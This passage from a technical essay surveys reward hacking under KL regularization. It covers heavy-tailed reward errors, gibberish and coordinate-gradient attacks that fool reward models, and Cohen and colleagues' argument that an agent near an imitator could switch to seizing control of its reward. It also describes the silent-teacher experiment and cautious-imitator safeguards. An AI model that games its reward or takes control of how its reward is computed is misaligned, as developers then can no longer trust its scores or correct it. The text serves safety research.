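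Theorem 5 requires the error X to be subexponential, a condition slightly stronger than heavy-tailed, under which a very large sum of two independent draws is almost always due to just one of them. It also requires the tail of true utility V to be lighter than X's by more than a linear factor. Suppose instead that the gap is smaller, with a chance of exceeding x of 1/x² for the error and 1/x^2.5 for true utility. Of the outcomes scoring above 10,000, only about 1% have high true utility, but their utility averages about 17,000, which brings the average over all selected outcomes to about 165. At a threshold of a million, the share falls to 0.1%, but the overall average rises to about 1,700, even though error accounts for nearly all the high scores.

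The exponential error in the table satisfies neither theorem. Selection raises true utility by one standard deviation, and further selection adds nothing.

### When true utility is heavy-tailed too

If true utility V has a sufficiently heavier tail than the error X, the two variables exchange roles in Theorem 5. The error returns to its average, and true utility accounts for nearly all of a very high score. Thomas and Kwa found that if the tails are equally heavy, a very high score is equally likely to be almost entirely true utility or almost entirely error, so a developer who selects the highest-scoring plan gets an excellent plan half the time.

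A small difference in scale can greatly change these odds, depending on the kind of heavy tail. Suppose errors are typically twice as large as true values. If the chance of exceeding x falls as 1/x² for both, true utility accounts for one in five very high scores, however high the threshold. If the chance is instead exp(−√x) for the error, the error exceeds 100 about 63 times as often as true utility does, and 10,000 about 10^18 times as often. In this second case, average true utility returns to its starting point as the threshold rises, even though both variables are heavy-tailed and have the same shape.

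Kwa and colleagues simulated this with best-of-n, using up to 65,536 samples. True utility had twice the standard deviation of the error whenever the error's variance was finite. With normal errors, the selected sample's true utility kept rising with n. With moderately heavy-tailed errors, it peaked at roughly 100 to 1,000 samples in five of six combinations, and near the largest n tested in the sixth. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite, true utility never rose appreciably. So an error that is small in ordinary samples can still determine which sample is selected when selection is strong enough.

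Thomas and Kwa applied the model to a case in which an AI writes proposals for alignment research and those that people rate highly are kept. They did not know whether proposal quality is heavy-tailed, so they recommended looking for an evaluation method with light-tailed errors. That advice is sound if the errors are independent of quality, because Theorem 6 holds for any unbounded V with a finite average.

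### Light-tailed errors that depend on true utility

If the error is independent of true utility V, selecting for a high score never lowers the average V. For any fixed error x, a score of at least t requires V to be at least t − x, which cannot lower the average of V. The same is then true after averaging over errors.

Without independence, this guarantee fails even for an evaluator that is right on average. Suppose half of all plans are worth 1 and the evaluator scores them correctly, while the other half are worth −1 and the evaluator scores them 10 too high or 10 too low with equal probability. Every plan that scores above 5 is then worth −1, so selecting those plans lowers average true utility from 0 to −1, even though the errors average zero for both kinds of plan and never exceed 10. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023), the technical appendix to the first post, gives a more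 general construction with unbounded values.

Kwa and colleagues give a light-tailed example in a footnote. True utility V is normal with standard deviation 1. The error is normal with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. As the threshold rises, the average true utility of outcomes above it tends to 1, not to 0 as they state. Very high scores come almost entirely from the middle range, where there are errors. Within that range, an outcome with V = 1 needs a smaller error to reach the threshold than one with V = 0, so it is more likely to reach it. The average is about 0.6 at a threshold of 10 and 0.96 at 100.

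The footnote's main point still holds after the correction. With independent normal errors, true utility would grow without limit, but here it stops at one standard deviation. With a small change, making the error's standard deviation 2/(1 + V²) so that it shrinks smoothly as V moves away from zero, average true utility returns to 0, as the footnote claims.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) studies a more realistic kind of dependence. It considers questions whose answers are either right or wrong, and a reward model whose scores follow one normal distribution for right answers and another for wrong ones. If the wrong answers' scores have a lower average but a larger spread, the accuracy of best-of-n rises at first as n grows, then falls toward zero.

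Suppose half of a model's answers are right. Right answers score 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The table gives the share of right answers among those that score above a threshold.

| Threshold | Wrong answers' standard deviation 1.5 | Wrong answers' standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 66% | 76% |
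| 3 | 50% | 94% |
| 5 | 7% | 99.1% |
| 6 | 0.9% | 99.7% |

The errors in both columns are light-tailed throughout. In the right-hand column, the error is independent of whether the answer is correct, apart from a constant, and selection approaches perfect accuracy. A moderate difference in spread is enough to reverse this result.

Yano and colleagues estimate the number of samples at which wrong answers catch up as exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ), where μ and σ are the averages and standard deviations for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. This gives a rough scale, not the exact best n. In the example, it is about 7, but it would be about 3,000 if the wrong answers' standard deviation were 1.25 instead of 1.5. This sensitivity matters for developers because a test with 100 samples could look safe when one with 10,000 would not.

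They also propose a way to stop early without knowing which answers are right. It fits two normal curves to the scores and assumes the one with the higher average represents the right answers. This fails on questions where the reward model scores wrong answers higher from the start.

The reward error X and true utility V are probably dependent in practice. Thomas and Kwa point out that more complicated plans probably have larger effects and are harder to evaluate, so both V and X vary more among them. Dependence can also help, since a formal proof may be both very valuable and easy to check. A reader who reviewed their post considered independence implausible because a proxy is usually accurate in the situations that led people to choose it but can be unrelated to the goal elsewhere. For example, smiles ordinarily indicate happy people, but not in a world full of smiling dolls.

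Gao and colleagues saw true utility fall during training, even though the reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured look light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suggest that reward error may depend on true utility, because a policy optimized for high error may produce features that the proxy scores highly and people dislike. They also allow that a better search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or that OpenAI's reward models had heavier-tailed errors than the open ones. Dependence seems the most likely explanation, because it doesn't require extreme scores and reward models are known to be less accurate on unfamiliar text.

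### What the scores look like

To test whether real rewards are heavy-tailed, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with both models. They also had Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens, each starting from five random tokens, and scored these with Starling.

The Pythia model's scores for random tokens were close to normally distributed, and so were Starling's scores for Llama's text. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with a heavier tail than a normal distribution and at least one outlier. The Llama result is more relevant because the risk depends on the tail of the scores under the reference model, and no developer uses random tokens as a reference model.

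One test used the Hill estimator, which divides each of the k largest values by the (k+1)th largest and averages the natural logarithms of these ratios. If the chance of exceeding x falls like 1/x^a, the estimate should settle near 1/a as k varies. For Llama's text it never settled, which is evidence against a power law. For random tokens it was about 0.20 among the highest scores, which matches a tail of 1/x⁵, but it fluctuated when lower scores were included.

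An estimate of 0.20 by itself is weak evidence of a heavy tail, since the estimator gives positive values for light-tailed data too. It gives about 0.15 for the top 100 of 30,000 draws from an exponential distribution with mean 1. The estimate also depends on where zero is. Adding 10 to every draw reduces it to about 0.06 without changing the tail's shape. This is a particular problem for reward models trained on comparisons, because only differences between their scores are meaningful.

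A sample of n replies also can't reliably reveal errors rarer than about one in n. If one reply in a million had an enormous score, 16,000 samples would miss it 98% of the time, and the rest of the distribution could look ordinary.

### Searching for extreme scores

Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched for high-scoring text directly. They used Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a method that repeatedly changes individual tokens to raise a score and that attackers use to get around chatbots' safety training. After 1,000 rounds, the best text had a Starling reward of only 2.24 and a log-probability of −1,339.7 nats under Llama 2-chat.

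They considered a policy that produces this text 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama. Its KL divergence is approximately

0.01 × (ln 0.01 + 1,339.7) = 13.35 nats.

The paper prints a minus sign before 1,339.7, which would make the divergence negative, but its result is right. The paper also gives the gain in average reward as 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329) = 0.0257, but that expression equals 0.0190. The printed result is correct if Llama's average reward is −0.3329, so the paper probably dropped a minus sign.

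Both gains are tiny. With the same 13.35 nats, a developer could sample at random from the highest-reward 1 in 630,000 of Llama's own replies. If rewards are normally distributed, that would raise the average reward by almost five standard deviations. If the strange text appears 1% of the time, it would need a reward of about 100 to raise the average by 1.

A stronger attack has since found much larger errors. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model by reinforcement learning but replaced its tokens according to a fixed rule before the reward model scored them. This turned fluent text into gibberish, and the language model learned which gibberish scored best. Against a reward model that had ranked first on a public benchmark, the more successful version of the attack reached an average reward of 43.8, compared with 17.5 for answers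 written by GPT-5. All 800 of its test outputs scored higher than the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. Random tokens scored −3.4 on average, and none scored higher than GPT-5, so sampling random text would not have revealed the problem.

This finding makes the earlier search less reassuring, but it doesn't establish a heavy tail under the reference model, because an ordinary chat model almost never writes 2,048 tokens of gibberish. At roughly 10 nats per token, the rate for the text that Kwa and colleagues found, one such output would have a log-probability of about −20,000 nats. Producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 200 nats and raise the average reward by 0.26. Repetitive gibberish is probably more predictable than that, and many different strings seem to work, but even at one nat per token, producing a single string 1% of the time would require 20 nats. A KL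 penalty should handle such errors well, and the attack was trained without one.

Zhang, Li and colleagues ran a similar attack with a KL penalty. The rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution's, and a second reward model's scores rose and then fell as training continued. Penalties that weight large probability ratios more heavily reduced both effects. But the setup removes much of a KL penalty's usual protection, because the reward model interprets the policy's token IDs using a different vocabulary. Even fluent text from the reference model therefore becomes gibberish to the reward model, so staying close to the reference model doesn't keep the text readable. The heavier tail also appeared in the trained policy's outputs, whereas the KL theorem concerns outputs from the reference model. A tail can be heavier than a normal distribution's and still be light. The same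 researchers write that common open reward models look approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

### Other measurements of tails

*Sample, Don't Search* (2025) found that the highest reward among n samples, after rescaling, closely followed a Gumbel distribution once n was at least 32. This is evidence against power-law rewards, because the highest of many draws approaches a Gumbel distribution when the draws are normal or exponential, but a different distribution when they follow a power law. It doesn't exclude every heavy tail. Lognormal distributions and those whose tails fall like exp(−√x) also lead to the Gumbel shape, and both have tails heavy enough for the KL theorem to apply.

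*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows how easily such measurements mislead. Zhou generated text with four open language models, scored its toxicity with an automatic classifier, and estimated a tail index. Like the Hill estimate, this index is 1/a for a power law, but it is zero for an exponential tail and negative for a bounded one. In a trial with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs appeared to raise the index from 0.69 to 0.97, but with 30,000 prompts the index was 0.907 without the noise and 0.916 with it.

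The classifier's scores can't have heavy tails because they are probabilities between 0 and 1, yet even those larger samples gave indices between 0.9 and 1.2, which seemed to indicate very heavy tails. Typical scores were around 0.003, so some could be hundreds of times larger before reaching 1. When Zhou converted each probability p to log(p/(1 − p)) and looked at the top 1%, the indices fell to between −0.18 and 0.

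It seems better to say that the shape of the tail depends on the scale than to call the second set of results its true shape, as Zhou does. A logarithm turns a power-law tail into an exponential one, and the high powers that Zhang, Li and colleagues used have the opposite effect. For a KL penalty, the relevant scale is that of the reward developers use in training.

Zhou studies toxicity scores rather than reward models, but the work also applies to the earlier measurements. Zhou notes that Kwa and colleagues did not fit a standard tail distribution or check that their estimate was stable across thresholds. By the formula Zhou uses, an index of 0.20 estimated from the top 1% of 30,000 scores would have a margin of error of about ±0.14.

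*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses "heavy tail" differently, to mean that many replies score close to the maximum reward. It estimates tails separately for each prompt, after scaling rewards to lie between 0 and 1. In its model, the chance of a score within 0.1 of the maximum is 1% when the tail parameter is 0.5 and 32% when it is 2. Its theory favors more cautious selection when many replies score near the maximum, because errors may then decide which one is selected. A high value of this parameter is not evidence of the unbounded extremes that the KL theorem needs.

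Overall, the evidence suggests that open reward models produce light-tailed rewards on ordinary text. There is much less evidence about errors, since nobody in these studies measured true utility, and almost none about rewards based on events in the world, such as an agent's profits.

### Pass-or-fail rewards

Some training uses a reward of 1 if an answer passes an automatic check and 0 otherwise. This reward can't take extreme values, so the KL theorem doesn't apply. But if true utility is also 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward error can't be independent of true utility unless the check is perfect, because the check can only overrate wrong answers and underrate right ones.

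Tilting multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, so the proportion of wrong answers among them stays the same as under the reference model. Suppose 20% of the reference model's answers are right and pass, 1% are wrong but pass, and the rest fail. A policy tilted until it always passes is right 95% of the time. On a harder task, right answers might make up only 0.01% of the reference model's output, while wrong answers that pass still make up 1%. The same training then produces a policy that always passes but is right 1% of the time.

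True utility rises in both cases, so neither is catastrophic Goodhart. On the hard task, however, 99% of answers would be wrong but pass the check, and developers watching only the pass rate would see complete success. How well a pass-or-fail reward works therefore depends on whether the reference model produces right answers more often than wrong answers that pass the check.

### Clipping and its cost

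Developers can also clip a reward that has no natural limit. Kwa and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter language model without clipping the reward, using PPO and a controller that adjusted the KL penalty toward a target. The proxy reward was a reward model's score plus an artificial, heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the model's text was reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later it contained little else, and the proxy reward exceeded a billion. They note that clipping would have prevented this.

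Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular training algorithm that Zhang, Huo and colleagues and Zhang, Li and colleagues both used, has a similar limit built in. It generates several replies to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight, the result can never exceed 2.65, however large the reward. This keeps one extreme reward from producing an enormous update, but the reply that received it still gets nearly all the credit in its group. GRPO did not prevent the collapse in Zhang, Li and colleagues' runs with artificially heavy-tailed rewards.

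Clipping rewards can lead training to a worse strategy when real gains or losses are heavy-tailed, as in Kwa and colleagues' example of stock trading. Suppose one strategy earns 1 every day, and another earns 2 on most days but loses 5,000 on one day in a thousand. The second strategy loses about 3 a day on average. If developers clip daily rewards to between −10 and 10, it appears to earn about 1.99 a day, so training pushes the model toward it.

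Clipping only the gains would avoid this mistake, because the agent would still see the full loss. It would also still protect against exploits with enormous rewards, since that requires only an upper limit. However, the agent would undervalue rare, genuine successes. For example, a strategy that loses 1 on most days and gains 5,000 on one day in a thousand earns about 4 a day on average, but with gains capped at 10 it appears to lose almost 1 a day.

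The trading example also shows that light-tailed rewards don't imply light-tailed errors. Scoring a loss of 5,000 as −10 overstates its true utility by 4,990. If real losses follow a power law, so do these errors, even though the proxy reward stays between −10 and 10. Kwa and colleagues considered it unusual for errors and true utility to be heavy-tailed when the reward is light-tailed, and for chatbot replies they may be right. But this would happen with a clipped reward for an agent whose mistakes can cause very large losses, and measuring the reward alone would not detect it.

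## A model held close to an imitator can still act unlike the people imitated

Clipping the reward does not fix faults in the reference model, which the arguments so far have mostly taken as given. Developers want to keep a policy close to demonstrators they trust, but they have only recordings of what those people did. They therefore train an imitator to predict the recordings and use it as the reference model. Cohen and colleagues proved in a 2024 paper that a policy can stay close to the imitator without staying close to the demonstrators, and that more recordings barely help.

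In Cohen and colleagues' setting, the proxy reward for an agent's whole lifetime lies between 0 and 1. A bounded reward is light-tailed, so the failure doesn't depend on extreme scores and clipping wouldn't prevent it. They worry about policies that come near the maximum. They argue that a capable agent might get there by taking control of how its reward is computed and stopping people from interfering. They want the KL budget to keep the agent's reward well below the maximum.

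### Closeness does not carry over

Suppose the demonstrators never take a certain action and the imitator takes it one time in 1,000. The demonstrators' KL divergence from the imitator is −ln(0.999), or about 0.001 nats. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the demonstrators, because the policy sometimes takes an action they never take. The divergence from the demonstrators is infinite for any nonzero probability of that action.

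Training an imitator to predict people reduces a divergence averaged over what people do, so it only weakly discourages the imitator from giving some probability to actions they never take. A KL budget instead limits a divergence averaged over what the policy does, and the policy can concentrate on those actions. If the imitator gives an action a probability of one in 1,000, a policy that always takes it diverges from the imitator by only 6.9 nats.

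Even one forbidden action in a trillion years would make the divergence infinite, so an infinite divergence isn't alarming in itself. The greater concern is how likely the imitator is to do harmful things that no demonstrator would do.

### Why a careful imitator can't rule out simple behavior

A Bayesian imitator assigns a prior weight to each of many candidate models of the demonstrators. After every recorded action, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model gave that action. It predicts by taking the weighted average of the models' predictions. Cohen and colleagues study the broadest version, Solomonoff induction, in which the candidates are all possible prediction programs and each extra bit of length halves a program's prior weight.

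Their Theorem 1 concerns an event that has never happened, such as the agent's first email to the White House. For every program that predicts the demonstrators, a second program makes identical predictions until the event happens, then predicts actions that earn nearly the most proxy reward. The second program is longer because it must also describe the event, the reward and a search for high-scoring actions. If it is Δ bits longer, its prior weight is 2^−Δ times that of the first.

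Until the event happens, both programs give every recorded action the same probability, so no recording can change the ratio of their weights. When the event first happens, the reward-seeking programs together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives at least that much probability to the reward-seeking course of action. A policy that follows this course has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ ln 2, or 0.69 nats per bit. (The printed theorem divides by ln 2 where the proof multiplies, which gives a looser limit of 1.44 nats per bit.)

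If Δ is 30 bits, the reward-seeking programs hold about one billionth of the weight, and switching to their behavior adds at most 20.8 nats of divergence in total, whether the agent takes 100 more actions or 100 million. Each action that fits the reward-seeking programs better than the others raises their weight, so the imitator soon predicts reward-seeking behavior and further actions add almost no divergence.

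Increasing the data from a million recorded actions to a trillion would leave the ratio of weights unchanged. More data can only rule out simple events as triggers for the switch, because an event can no longer trigger it once it has happened and the demonstrators have carried on as before. But Cohen and colleagues also prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. Their proof relies on the fact that reaching a particular time step is always a new event. For example, there is always a power of two between any step and twice that step. An agent that has run for a billion steps would therefore reach the next power of two within another billion, and specifying that power takes about five bits plus some overhead. Waiting uses none of the KL budget, because the policy can copy the imitator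 in the meantime.

The extra program also needs a number that determines when the search stops. This number depends on the target reward and the probability of the history so far. By a rough count, 50 bits are enough to come within 1% of the best achievable reward, even if the history's probability were one in 2 to the billionth power. This part of Δ grows only with the logarithm of the history's improbability, so the limit is nearly independent of the amount of data.

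The theorem's main weakness is that nobody has calculated Δ for a realistic case. Cohen and colleagues call the fixed part small, consisting of code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. In an ordinary programming language, that could still take thousands of bits. If Δ were 2,000 bits, the limit would be about 1,390 nats, and the theorem would not apply to a lifetime budget of 20 nats. It would still rule out relying on a budget that grows with the length of the run, because at 0.01 nats per token an agent would reach 1,390 nats after 139,000 tokens.

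A KL penalty can keep this switch rare if the agent's total reward has a low ceiling, because the penalty then limits how much more likely the agent is to switch than the imitator. But rewards usually add up over a run. If an agent collects 1,000 rewards of up to 1 each, switching could gain up to 1,000 with the same KL divergence of 20.8 nats, and a β of 0.1 would give no protection.

Cohen and colleagues attribute the problem to using an imperfect copy of the demonstrators as the reference model, not to the choice of KL divergence. They compare KL divergence with total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Under a 1% limit on total variation distance, the best policy moves 1% of its probability to reward-maximizing actions, even if the reference model perfectly copies demonstrators who never take them. With the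 same reference model, a finite KL budget would forbid those actions completely.

### The silent teacher

No computer can run Solomonoff induction, so Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model several generations old by 2026. They used the base version, which only predicts text. Mixtral wrote the student's part of a conversation, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's part. Mixtral was also the agent's reference model. After each student reply, a small sentiment classifier scored how positive the reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

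Cohen and colleagues first tried a fixed KL penalty per token but couldn't find a setting that worked. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty became too small to matter, and a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. They then built a KL budget into the policy itself. Before each token, the network sets how much of the remaining budget to use, then blends its own preferences with Mixtral's predictions to produce that much divergence. Three agents had a budget of 20 nats per episode and four had 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others.

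The agents gradually fell silent. When the teacher says nothing, the student tends to say nothing too, and the classifier gives an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Silence earns more reward because the agent is rewarded for every reply, and empty exchanges are short, so more of them fit in an episode. Suppose an ordinary exchange takes 32 tokens and always scores a perfect 1, so that an episode earns 8. If a silent exchange takes 8 tokens and scores 0.5, a silent episode earns 16.

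The 20-nat agents used much of their divergence budget on the first few empty turns, and further empty turns added little divergence. They also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more exchanges. The 10-nat agents' budget was too small for the spacing change, and they fell silent less reliably.

GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts and usually chose the one from the less optimized teacher. The table gives the share of comparisons in which it did so, with margins of error of about 2 to 5 percentage points.

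| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral over the 10-nat agents | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Mixtral over the 20-nat agents | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agents over the 20-nat agents | 82.3% | 85.7% |

The harm here is mild. Cohen and colleagues write that the silence would probably seem condescending. They also acknowledge that the experiment tests only part of their argument. The experiment supports the claims that a real imitator gives simple behavior a meaningful probability and that reinforcement learning can find and amplify it. It doesn't show that behavior is simple because it maximizes reward, since silence happens to be both simple and rewarded. The conversations also didn't depend on an unprecedented event. A language model's ordinary tendency to continue a repeated pattern could explain why the silence came to incur little regularization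 penalty.

The experiment weakens the objection to the theorem that training might never find such a policy. A log ratio of 20 nats corresponds to behavior that the reference model would show in roughly one episode in 485 million. Training lasted 6 million steps, so the agents could not have relied on sampling the whole pattern from Mixtral. They could learn it gradually, because each extra empty turn saved tokens that they could use to earn more rewards.

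It is less certain that the agents moved further from human teachers than from Mixtral. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 such conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, they infer that the 10-nat agents were more than 10 nats from the people who wrote the data. This inference holds if the agents almost always repeatedly said nothing. If they did so in only half of their episodes, human teachers would have to do so in fewer than one in two billion conversations for the inference to hold. The behavior may well be that rare, but nobody measured how often human teachers do it.

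### Why total divergence matters more than divergence per token

Cohen and colleagues retrained the agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the divergence from Mixtral allowed per token. The 10-nat agents still left about the same share of their turns empty as before, and the 20-nat agents left a larger share empty. Once an agent has switched to a simple pattern, a longer episode only gives it more time to continue that pattern.

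Budgets of 20 nats over 512 tokens and 10 nats over 256 both average about 0.04 nats per token, but they allowed quite different behavior because 20 nats were enough to establish the silence firmly and 10 were not. Total divergence is also easier to interpret, because it measures how much evidence an observer would expect to gather that the trained policy, rather than the reference model, wrote the text. Twenty nats correspond to odds of about 485 million to one, regardless of the number of tokens.

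Developers who report only the average per token can therefore miss a switch, especially in long runs. In a run of a million tokens, a 20-nat switch adds 0.00002 nats per token. A limit of 0.01 nats per token would allow 10,000 nats over the same run.

A small limit on total divergence also rules out harmless changes that recur throughout a long text. Suppose a model has two equally common ways to phrase each sentence, and training teaches it always to use the clearer one. That adds 0.69 nats per sentence, or 69 nats over 100 sentences. A 20-nat limit would prevent most of this improvement but still allow the switch to silence. Total divergence measures how much a policy has changed, but it doesn't distinguish many small improvements from one large change for the worse.

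One forum reader compared the failure to adversarial images, in which small changes fool a classifier. To separate the two transcripts, the reader suggested requiring text to look normal at several scales, from single tokens to a high-level summary. The clearer phrasing would barely change a summary, but the other transcript might be summarized as "the teacher said nothing".

This would work only if summaries had their own, stricter limit. The divergence between two policies' summaries cannot exceed the divergence between their full texts, so a 20-nat limit on summaries adds nothing to a 20-nat limit on text. Suppose the imitator shows some behavior one time in a billion. A 20-nat limit lets the policy show it about 97% of the time, but a 1-nat limit on summaries would reduce that to about 6%. The reader acknowledged that nobody had tested whether the policies developers want would look ordinary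 in summary. "Ordinary" would also still be defined relative to the imitator, so a stricter limit would reduce the imitator's errors without removing them.

### Whether real imitators hedge like ideal ones

The theorem assumes an imitator that stays uncertain in new situations. There is some reason to think neural networks resemble Solomonoff induction. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites several recent papers that find that large networks are biased toward simple explanations. But a network can have that bias without being properly uncertain.

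Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, trained a neural network to imitate recordings of a robot hand opening a door. The range of actions to which the network gave substantial probability was narrow near the recorded movements. In unfamiliar positions, that range shrank almost to nothing instead of widening, although the network had no evidence there to justify such confidence.

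Such an imitator holds a policy very tightly to the wrong behavior. Two normal distributions with the same spread σ and averages that differ by 1 have a KL divergence of 1/(2σ²), which is half a nat when σ is 1 and 5,000 nats when σ is 0.01. With the smaller spread, a policy would have to stay near the imitator's guess even though no demonstrator acted that way. Rudner and colleagues found that such imitators made training slow and unstable, and that using a different kind whose uncertainty grew away from the data fixed the problem.

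Hedging can also be useful. In *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) point out that an imitator that copies only the actions in its recordings may give no probability to a good action the demonstrator takes occasionally. Reinforcement learning that samples from this imitator might then never discover the action. They trained robot policies to keep a wider range of actions where recordings were scarce, and later reinforcement learning worked better in simulation and on real robots. However, allowing for this uncertainty also gives the agent access to actions the demonstrator would never take.

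These results make it less certain that the theorem describes current systems, but they don't support the optimists' premise that staying close to a human-like model means staying close to people. Overconfident and open-minded imitators both differ from the demonstrators in new situations. For language models, the silent-teacher experiment is more relevant than the robot studies, and it suggests that Mixtral hedged enough for an agent to exploit.

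### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with the cautious one described in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The cautious imitator ranks its models of the demonstrator by weight. It keeps each model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any kept model assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

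Suppose one model gives action A a 70% chance and action B a 30% chance, while another gives each 50%. The cautious imitator takes A half the time, takes B 30% of the time, and asks for help the other 20%. Now suppose an unprecedented event happens, and a third model predicts a reward-seeking action C with certainty. The first two models give C no probability, and the third gives none to A or B. The lowest probability for every action is therefore zero, so the imitator always asks for help. If the third model's weight is too low for the imitator to keep it, the imitator acts as before. It doesn't take C in either case.

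If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true demonstrator, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true model always stays among those kept. In that case, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does, so any policy's KL divergence from the demonstrator is no larger than its divergence from the cautious imitator. A policy within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the demonstrator.

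This closes the gap between imitator and demonstrator, but a budget of 10 nats still allows something the demonstrators do once in a trillion times to happen 39% of the time. The method gives complete protection only against actions the demonstrators have exactly zero probability of taking. Cohen and colleagues rely on this case when they say the method could prevent whatever demonstrators never attempt, but over enough time, there are very few actions that real people have exactly zero probability of taking.

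In the 2021 paper, Cohen and colleagues tested the cautious imitator on a small simulated problem in which a travel agent chooses restaurant features for three demanding clients, who quit if the choices clearly don't match their tastes. There were about half a million possible models of the agent. Across 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. About three-eighths of the steps involved a client request, so the imitator asked for help on roughly 4% of requests.

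The general theorems give much weaker guarantees. One limits the sum, over all time, of the cube of the probability of asking. With the settings from this example and equal prior weights, that limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to constrain behavior over 32,768 steps. Another theorem limits how much likelier an event can become when the imitator acts in place of the demonstrator. With the same settings and number of steps, this limit is uninformative unless the event's probability under the demonstrator is below about exp(−6 × 10¹⁹). The theorems establish that asking eventually becomes rare and that sufficiently unlikely events stay unlikely, but a developer couldn't use these numbers to show that a system is safe.

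The method also requires the true demonstrator to be among the candidate models, which is rarely realistic when the demonstrator is a person. Developers must choose α without knowing the demonstrator's prior weight, and nobody knows how to compute a good approximation for large language models. An ensemble of several trained networks might help, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one where catastrophe is possible unless strong evidence shows that it covers all the important possibilities. If every network in the ensemble gives the same harmful action some probability, taking the minimum of their probabilities won't remove it.

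*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) offers a related method that developers can already run. It draws an output from one of several models and is less likely to accept it if some of the models assign it a low probability. After R rejected attempts, it returns no answer. The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the safest s models. Developers choose s but don't need to know which models are the safest. But even harmless language models may assign very different probabilities to the same text. If each attempt has a 1% chance of acceptance, 100 attempts still end without an answer 37% of the time.

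Ebtekar and Cohen use the imitator's uncertainty about new situations as a safeguard. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but starts out believing that a huge loss, −L, is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it expects them to continue in familiar situations. But it can't rule out the loss after an unprecedented event, so its predicted reward falls and a trusted mentor takes over. If L is large enough, the agent is never the first to cause any event below a chosen level of complexity. L must double for each extra bit of complexity, though, so covering 30-bit events requires a loss about a billion times larger than covering the simplest ones. The agent also can't be the first to cause simple events that are good, and no computer can run it exactly.

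Quantilizers and other methods that keep an agent close to its demonstrators have a similar drawback. Cohen and colleagues accept that their fix limits how far an agent can surpass people, though they expect it to allow somewhat superhuman performance without catastrophe.

Some need for help may be unavoidable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that without further assumptions, any learning algorithm either asks a mentor constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. An algorithm can avoid catastrophe while asking less and less often if the mentor's behavior comes from a class that is learnable when mistakes are harmless. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to agents that must also earn high rewards. It avoids Bayesian calculation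 by assuming that what an agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. The agent then needs a reliable measure of similarity, because it won't ask for help if it mistakes a new situation for a familiar one.

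## A guarantee for proxies that correlate with true utility under the reference model

A cautious imitator can keep an agent close to the people it imitates, but it does not correct errors in the proxy reward. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) takes the reference policy as given and proves a lower bound on the true utility of any policy near it. The bound allows errors that depend on true utility and needs only finite variances, so it covers many heavy-tailed rewards. But it requires a measure of closeness other than the KL divergence between the two policies' actions.

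### What counts as reward hacking

One example is a simulated highway where a few autonomous cars merge from an on-ramp among human drivers. The designers want short commutes, and they reward high average speed, which correlates with short commutes in ordinary traffic. But a policy trained only for speed learns to stop a car on the ramp forever. Highway traffic then flows freely, average speed rises, and the cars stuck on the ramp never arrive.

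Laidlaw and colleagues build their definition of reward hacking on this pattern. A proxy reward must have a positive correlation ρ with true utility over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking happens when a policy optimized for such a proxy has lower true utility than the reference policy. The first condition excludes rewards that were never sensible proxies, such as the negative of true utility. Under the second, a policy that improves on the reference isn't reward hacking, even if it falls far short of the best possible policy.

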